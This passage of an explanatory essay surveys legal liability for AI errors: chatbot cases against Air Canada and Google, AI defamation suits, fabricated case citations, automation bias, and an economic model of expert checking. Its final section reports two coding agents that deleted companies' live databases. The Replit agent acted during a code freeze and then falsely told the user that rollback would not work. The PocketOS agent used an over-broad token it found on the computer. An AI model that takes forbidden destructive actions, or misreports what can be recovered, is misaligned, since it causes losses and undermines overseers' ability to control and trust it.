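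By much the same reasoning, Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because a customer cannot know which part of an airline's website is accurate. Finally, the reliance had to cause a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Air Canada could easily have produced the real bereavement fare but did not, so Rivers assumed that the figure would not have helped the airline and used the $380 from the phone call.

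The finding of carelessness is the weakest of these. Rivers had no evidence about how Air Canada had built, tested or monitored the chatbot. He inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to justify it. An airline with records showing that it regularly tested its chatbot against its own policies might have won on this point, so the ruling is a poor guide to whether a careful company is liable when its chatbot gets something wrong.

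### The chatbot as a separate entity

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called it "a remarkable submission". The famous phrase is Rivers's interpretation of the defence, not the airline's wording. The defence he reported was broader and arguably stranger, because it would also have covered information given by employees over the phone.

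Rivers rejected the argument in a few sentences. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The false statement to the customer was therefore the airline's own, so Rivers did not need to ask whether software can act for itself.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets its conditions of carriage, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers refused to accept the airline's account of the terms without the document. The case therefore did not settle whether a well-drafted clause could have shifted the risk to Moffatt.

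### How far the ruling reaches

A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, and an employee argued it for the airline. Within days, Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis in a message to a mailing list of fellow private-law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

The case may not involve AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt consulted it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone at the airline may have typed the wrong rule into a script, in which case the chatbot only repeated a human error.

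A German case from 2026 fills some of these gaps. When someone asked the AI chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic company, about the company's two managing directors, it described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor held such a title (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. According to the judgment, the clinic's own pages had never described the directors as specialists, although they had advertised specialist titles for other doctors.

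The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. It treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and describes the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's site. The Hamm court is much more senior than Rivers's tribunal, but it heard a different kind of claim. A consumer association was enforcing competition law, so no patient had to prove reliance or loss. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic had permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

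### An accusation its only reader did not believe

Moffatt was a customer who believed the chatbot's answer and spent money because of it. Mark Walters, an American radio host, had none of these advantages when he sued OpenAI for defamation, the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation by telling others something false about them.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, the ABA Journal reported. After more queries it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and he never published it.

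In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each enough on its own to end the case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes them at length.

Her first reason was that the output did not defame Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated warnings that it might do so again. The lawsuit was also newer than the model's training data. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking, and Riehl himself did not believe it.

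Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because any developer that offered a language model would be liable for its every mistake, however careful the developer had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had none. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce such errors "industry-leading", and nobody disputed this.

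Because Walters was a public figure, American constitutional law also required him to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He could not prove that either, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Cason's view of negligence matters well beyond defamation. Experiments like the one by Kaddour and colleagues make mistakes foreseeable, but a claimant in her court would also have had to identify a precaution that competent developers take and the defendant skipped. One difficulty with this test, according to Eric Goldman's blog, is that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard, and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

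Walters's case was so weak that it settles little. If Riehl had believed the accusation and printed it, Walters could have argued that his reputation was damaged, and Riehl could have been liable for repeating it, much as lawyers are answerable for invented cases they put in court filings. An English court might also have dismissed the claim. English law requires serious harm, and a statement read by one person who didn't believe it is unlikely to meet that requirement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

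### Google's summaries in Munich

The Munich regional court considered a stronger claim in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Google's search engine shows AI Overviews, short summaries written by a language model, alongside its links. When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, demands for payment of bills already settled, and frequent name changes.

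The model had mixed the publisher up with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher. The bank's agent made the same kind of mistake with the Kellers.

The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

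Under German law, a search engine has to act on other people's pages only once someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. Google relied on that rule, but the court refused to apply it because the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, which made them Google's own statements. Google had introduced the model, only Google could influence its algorithms, and it could have checked the overview against the linked pages without contacting anyone. The judges added that search engines enjoy their privilege because nobody could use the internet without them, and that people can manage perfectly well without AI summaries.

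The court also saw that there would be a gap in responsibility if Google were not directly responsible. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation, and Google would have had no duty to remove any falsehood that took real work to detect. This is a practical problem similar to Matthias's responsibility gap, and the judges solved it by attributing the statement to the company that offered the system.

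They could do so without finding anyone careless, because German law does not require fault for an order to stop. Such an order helps a victim less than damages would, though each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The judges thought a milder rule might require Google to check a statement only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide because the publisher had complained twice.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging, citing Hamm and 2025 rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. These rulings all favor such liability, but they rest on different statutes, the Frankfurt court accepted it only in principle, and the Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule. Google was contesting the Munich decision in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

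### What a general warning is worth

Most AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In terms quoted by the think tank AEI, OpenAI tells users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". The law firm Benesch reads Walters as holding that such warnings stop a chatbot's statements from counting as assertions of fact. If that is right, few defamation claims against AI developers could succeed.

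Cason's reasoning supports a narrower conclusion because she relied on what Riehl knew, and the most useful things he knew were specific to the answer he received. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link, and the lawsuit was too recent to be in its training data. Both facts gave him a reason to doubt that answer. A general notice appears under true and false answers alike, so it cannot help anyone identify the false ones.

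Google made a version of the argument in a Munich court, saying that users know they must not trust AI output blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it. The overview read as a complete answer and did not indicate that it might be unreliable. The judges also observed that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

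That last point seems right for any company that sells its system as a way to save effort. Air Canada's chatbot was meant to save customers from searching through policy pages. A notice telling them to search the pages anyway would have defeated that purpose.

Warnings still have some value. AEI argues that the outcome in Walters encourages companies to be open about their products' faults, and a court that ignored warnings would weaken that incentive. People can also use a fallible tool sensibly by checking only the answers that matter. A warning can therefore reasonably count against a professional who skips an easy check before relying on an answer. It should count much less against a customer who asks an airline about its own rules, because no better authority exists.

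A warning should count for least against people who never see it. The Munich publisher could not protect itself by reading Google's search results sceptically. Scepticism could not have protected Maria Keller's daughter either, because her account closed without anybody having to believe the agent. Tedone adds that warnings may lose force even with people who see them, since people will increasingly take AI's answers as fact as it becomes more accurate and familiar.

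### Starbuck v. Google

An American court may soon have to decide how much a warning protects a developer that already knows about a particular falsehood. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products. These included claims that he had been accused of rape, had been convicted of a crime and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true.

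On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She did not decide who is right, because at this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. She also did not rule on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that it can.

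Google relied on Walters and on its own disclaimers. Adams replied that Cason had seen the evidence before deciding Walters, but that nobody had yet shown her what Google's disclaimers contained or which users saw them. Delaware law also doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement, so one of the reasons Walters lost doesn't apply.

The cases also differ in what each company had been told, which could matter more. Starbuck alleges that he complained publicly in December 2023 and that his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Walters could show only that OpenAI knew its model made mistakes in general. If Starbuck's letters identified these particular falsehoods, and the responsible people at Google could have stopped them but did nothing, he would have evidence of actual malice that Walters lacked.

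His most unusual evidence is the chatbot's statements about itself. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant falsehood. Adams let both admissions stand for now. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately, though she called the theory "sensational". Calvert (2026) examines the same theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

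Without support, these admissions prove very little. A language model can generate a precise number of users as easily as a criminal record, and a confession of bias may simply result from how someone phrased the question. Google's internal records would be far better evidence on both points, and Starbuck can now request them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

Other claims have not progressed as far. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta over its chatbot. *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says a case filed against xAI in California in January 2026 may test whether AI-generated images can defame someone by implication. In Delaware, Starbuck must still show that other people received the statements. He alleges that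 two people approached him in 2025 after reading such statements, but his lawyer has told the court that identifying them may be a problem.

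## Invented case citations: the duty of the person who signs

Courts hold lawyers responsible for everything they file, including text that an AI system wrote. *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge Kevin Castel decided in New York in June 2023, made this widely known.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". It supplied excerpts from decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but did not look up any of the cases, because he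 trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, and it answered that one of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, "does indeed exist" and was available on the main legal databases. It is unclear whether he believed this, though the popular version of the story says he did. In May 2023 he told the court that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". But in June he said that he had asked only once he strongly suspected Varghese was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

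Asking the model was a poor check because models are bad at reviewing their own work. Schwartz also knew of a good check, which was to enter the citation on a free website that displays decisions. He had looked for Varghese and failed to find it before filing at least one of the documents that relied on it.

Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca later sent the court excerpts from the invented decisions. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after the 15 March report. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Damien Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

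### The English rule

Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) set out the duty for lawyers in England and Wales in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which her court heard together with another case.

In one, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five nonexistent decisions on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing. She denied using AI, and nobody established where the citations came from. Sharp thought Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied about it, either of which would be contempt of court. In the other case, a client with an £89.4 million claim had done his own research with AI tools, and his solicitor had submitted the results to the court without checking them. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge to whom the solicitor was citing it.

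Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source before they advise a client or address a court. Such sources include the National Archives' database of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers have the same duty when somebody else did the AI research, just as they do when they rely on a trainee's work.

A tax tribunal had earlier suggested ways to reduce the danger, including telling the AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp did not think this materially reduced the risk, and the instruction could not prevent an error the tool made confidently.

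The consequences depend on what the lawyer knew. Contempt requires knowledge that the material is false, or at least no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness is not enough. Carelessness can still lead to an order to pay the other side's wasted costs, and the court will usually refer the lawyer to a regulator. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. Sharp's court referred Forey, the law centre's solicitor and the solicitor in the other case to their regulators, but did not start contempt proceedings.

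American federal courts reach a similar result through Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By presenting a document, a lawyer certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Neither country's rule depends on how the model went wrong or whether its developer took care.

### Rulings of 2026

In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one of Hersh's briefs. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases. The appeal was about whether another lawyer at her firm had properly investigated a client's claims before suing.

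Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent her more questions, including whether she had used AI. She named several legal databases in her answers, but the judges searched the free ones and did not find the quotations. She also admitted using AI, but the judges did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it had ever been one.

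Her court had considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that spells the duty out, requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". In England, the Civil Justice Council has consulted on the use of AI to prepare court documents, as Pratt (2026) describes in *Lawyers using AI*.

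Other American appeals courts have taken the same line as Elrod's:

- The Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 over nonexistent cases in a brief and sent its order to her state's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).
- The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers over more than 24 fake citations, along with other misconduct (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* has the details).
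- In United States v. Farris, the Sixth Circuit added that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use" and listed six steps for lawyers who use AI, as AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts.

AI systems can invent facts as well as case citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony for an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

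English prosecutors were found twice in one year to have cited cases that do not exist. The first incident, two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court, emerged in July 2026 (LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026)). The second involved R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions, about a boy who was 11 at the time of an alleged offence. A senior prosecutor had decided in April to continue the case against him, and her written record referred three times to a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the mistake only after receiving the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. The judges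 called the first prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome, as Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

### How many cases there are

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He started his database in April 2025 and adds to it through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels information from decisions.

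Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had invented. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Many of the people involved are members of the public representing themselves. In February, Elrod counted 239 cases in the database that involved American lawyers.

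The total misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a court corrected without writing about them. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to obtain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

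The number of cases Charlotin logs each quarter is now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he does not think invented citations are a major problem, all things considered. Elrod had written in February that the problem was getting worse. Part of the decline could come from a shift from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which are harder to catch.

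### What a check costs

Giving the signer the duty to check works well for invented cases because the check is easy and conclusive. One of the decisions Forey cited had the reference number of a dispute over a charity's business rates. Anyone could have discovered this by typing the number into the National Archives' website, without knowing about housing law or language models. The signer can also delete a bad citation before filing and lose only an argument that had no support.

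A lawyer who skips the check will often be caught, too. Opposing lawyers found the fakes in Mata and in Forey's case, and the judges found them in Hersh's. The prosecutor's nonexistent decision went undetected for almost six months because it was in an internal record that no opponent had seen. An AI agent's work inside a company is usually like that record, because there is no opponent with a reason to look for mistakes.

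Other errors take longer to find. A lawyer can check a quotation by searching the text of the decision, but has to read and understand the decision to check what it stands for. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. All of the cases were real, so searching for them would not have revealed the errors.

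Omissions are even worse because checking the citations does not reveal them. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* points out that confirming a citation does not show whether the system left out an important authority. The only way to be sure is to redo the research, which the lawyer was trying to avoid. Specialist products do not remove the problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although they may have improved since.

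The bank's mistake over the two Maria Kellers resembles an invented citation, because a clerk could have caught it in seconds by comparing their dates of birth. But properly checking an AI system's diagnosis may take a doctor as long as making the diagnosis, and in a clinic with no specialist, as in Matthias's lung cancer example, nobody can do it.

### When people check machines

Experts may defer to a machine's output even when they have time to check it. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias, and it leads people to miss the machine's errors or discount their own evidence.

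In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious breast scans looked. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 46%.

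Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the ordinary recommendations, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was about 85% with the ordinary recommendations and 73% with the altered ones.

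The experiment was small and compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Some of the difference may therefore reflect help that the group given bad advice did not get. Even so, the result is a reason for hospitals not to rely on a training course and a doctor's signature as their only safeguards.

Schwartz described something similar in court, saying that when he could not find Varghese, he thought it might be unpublished or difficult to access. His account is weak evidence because Castel rejected his claim that in late April he still did not know ChatGPT could invent cases. People also over-rely on colleagues, as LoDuca did on Schwartz.

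### The moral crumple zone

If people are bad at catching a machine's mistakes, holding them responsible for those mistakes can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish made this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame to protect the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

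One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions they had rarely practised flying by hand. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them draws attention away from a design that left them to watch a machine for hours and then made them take over when flying was hardest.

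Schwartz does not fit this description, because he chose the tool and could have dropped the cases. The paralegal in Forey's case fits it much better. She had sent the council an email that dismissed the fake citations as "cosmetic errors", and the documents suggested she had written it. Notes and internal emails later showed that Forey had drafted it and that the paralegal's supervisor had told her to send it. She had also relayed every warning. Sharp found her "not at fault in any way", but could do so only because the client had agreed to disclose confidential records.

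Courts have also made some allowance for signers with less control, reducing their punishment but not removing their duty. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work during her training, which her chambers disputed. Sharp decided not to pursue contempt partly because the court could not examine the people responsible for supervising Forey in proceedings against her alone. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

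The reply to Elish is that somebody must have the duty to check, because a person with nothing at stake will probably let a wrong answer through. Naming a responsible person can also change how an organisation works. Before the Ayinde case, the law centre did not check the citations that barristers supplied, but afterwards its head told all staff to check every one.

These positions are compatible if the named person can do the job. Suppose the Kellers' bank asks a clerk to approve 400 account closures in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, which is enough to compare two dates of birth but not to investigate a doubtful case. If the screen shows only the agent's conclusion that the account is a duplicate, the clerk has nothing to compare. And a clerk who would miss a target by rejecting closures has little power to refuse. A bank that provides the time, the underlying records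 and the freedom to refuse can fairly hold the clerk to account for a careless approval. Otherwise the responsibility belongs with the managers who designed the job. Sharp similarly warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts would ask what they had done to make sure lawyers met their duties.

### Who checks when someone else pays

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of when an expert, such as a doctor, architect or lawyer, will choose to check. The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option brings the expert a gain $V$, but with probability $q$ it turns out badly, which causes harm $H$ to somebody else and damages the expert's reputation by $d$.

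An AI system recommends one of the options. With probability $\rho$ its recommendation is sound, and otherwise it is a hallucination that is right only half the time, by luck. The expert can check at a cost $k$, which exposes a hallucination with probability $m$. An expert who has to pay for the harm will consider checking only if

$$\frac{m}{k} \ge \frac{q(H+d)}{V\,[\,q(H+d)-V\,]}$$

The left side measures how much detection the expert gets for the cost. If the developer pays for the harm instead, $H$ drops out of the formula and the expert risks only their reputation.

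The researchers illustrate the model with $V=4$, $d=4$, $H=20$, $q=0.3$, $m=0.8$ and $k=0.2$. The left side is then 4 and the right side about 0.56, so checking is worthwhile. Their formulas imply that a liable expert checks a recommendation to take the risk when $\rho$ is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Below that range, the AI is too unreliable to be useful, and the expert chooses the safe option. Above it, the expert trusts the AI without checking. If the developer pays, the expert in this example follows every recommendation to take the risk and never checks.

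This supports the courts' approach to citations, where the cost of checking, $k$, is tiny and the chance of catching a hallucination, $m$, is close to 1. Liability is less effective when checking is slow or difficult. With the same numbers, a liable expert stops checking altogether once $k$ rises about sevenfold, to 1.4, or once $m$ falls below about 11%. The expert then follows the AI unchecked if $\rho$ is above roughly 0.36, even though such a system can be wrong almost a third of the time. The victim still receives compensation, but liability no longer leads the expert to check.

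The model assumes the expert can always choose the safe option. Making a clerk pay would not prevent any harm if the clerk cannot refuse. The model also assumes experts weigh the odds correctly, and the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that.

De Chiara and colleagues find that a compromise rule, which makes the expert liable if the expert did not check and the developer liable if the expert did, leads to more checking than is worthwhile. If reputation matters little and nobody can prove what the check found, the expert may also discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway, because having checked is enough to shift liability to the developer. A company that relies on human approval should therefore record what the approver found as well as the approval itself.

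Another drawback of holding the expert liable is that it gives the developer no reason to improve the system. In the model, customers cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so they will not pay extra for it. Holding the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but weakens the expert's incentive to check. The better rule therefore depends on how accurate the AI already is. At middling accuracy, expert liability can be better because checking matters so much. Once the AI is accurate enough that experts would not check under either rule, developer liability is always better.

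That conclusion could eventually weaken the case for the rule in Mata and Ayinde, if AI legal research becomes so reliable that checking it is mostly wasted effort. But the prediction that developers will improve their systems only if they are liable looks too strong. Invented citations became less common in 2026 while courts were fining lawyers, not AI companies, and Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better technology. Customers can partly judge a model's accuracy from published tests and their own experience, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy were fully public, making the expert liable would give both the expert and the developer the right incentives. Outside auditors who measured accuracy and published the results would bring the market closer to that condition.

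## Replit and PocketOS: agents that deleted company databases

Lawyers can remove an invented case before they file a document, but an AI agent with access to live data may finish its work before anyone checks it. Coding agents deleted databases belonging to two companies, SaaStr in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026, and then wrote apologies blaming themselves. Both companies got their data back. If they hadn't, the suppliers' standard contracts would probably have left them with nearly all of the loss.

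### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit runs an online service where people describe an application in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, tried it in a 12-day experiment and posted about it as he went. The agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025).

Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted the live database anyway. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work.

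The agent was wrong. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's beginner's guide explained that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. If he had believed the agent and started again, a reversible deletion would have become a permanent loss. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database, so the agent's own account is not the only evidence of the deletion. He called it "unacceptable". Most other details come from Lemkin's posts. The Stack noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and considered the term "production" somewhat overstated for a pet project built quickly to test the product.

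The freeze seems to have been only a request, with nothing in the software to enforce it. After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a draft could not reach live data. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. NDTV (2025) reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

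### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a test area separate from the live service. The agent deleted the storage volume that held the live database.

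Crane, the founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a day later, when the data was still missing. Railway published its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after it had recovered the data. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events. In what follows, an API is an interface through which programs send commands to a service, and a token is a string of characters that works as a password for those commands.

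| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Crane created a Railway token to add and remove web domains | Crane's account |
| The agent met a mismatch in login credentials while working in staging | Crane's account |
| The agent found the token on the computer and used it to send one command deleting a volume | Both accounts, which reproduce the same command |
| The token gave access to everything in the account, and the API deleted the volume at once | Railway's account, which matches Crane's |
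| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane's account |
| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's explanation afterwards |

A confident error requires a wrong conclusion, and only the last row contains direct evidence of one. The command shows which volume the agent deleted, but not what the agent had concluded about it.

Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, PocketOS's clients had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the clients rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, though the payment system kept charging them.

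Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

The recovery showed that Crane was partly wrong about the backups. He had written, quoting Railway's documentation, that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed everything. Abdelwahab explained that the command had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters. Crane could hardly have known this, since Railway itself took days to find out whether those copies would help him.

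The two also disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. But Railway's *Public API* documentation describes tokens limited to one workspace, or to one environment within a project. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job needed. Crane still had a point, because the ordinary tokens in the documentation differ in where they work, and it describes none that allow domain changes but forbid deletions.

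### What the agents' confessions are worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer under the heading "It Confessed in Writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without verifying this or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted a safety rule from its instructions and concluded that it had "violated every principle" it was given.

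People take confessions seriously because few people falsely admit to something that will make them lose their job or their freedom. An AI agent faces no such penalty for confessing. The angry customer who questioned the agent also already knew what had gone wrong, and a language model can write a fitting apology from that information alone, just as a stranger could after reading the transcript.

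Some of the PocketOS agent's confession can be checked. A record of its actions would show whether it opened Railway's documentation before sending the command, and its instructions would show which rules it had. But no ordinary record can confirm that it "guessed", because that is a claim about the process that produced the command. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, and that text may not reflect the computation behind the earlier action.

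Experiments have found such mismatches in simpler tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, which did not match the steps they had traced.

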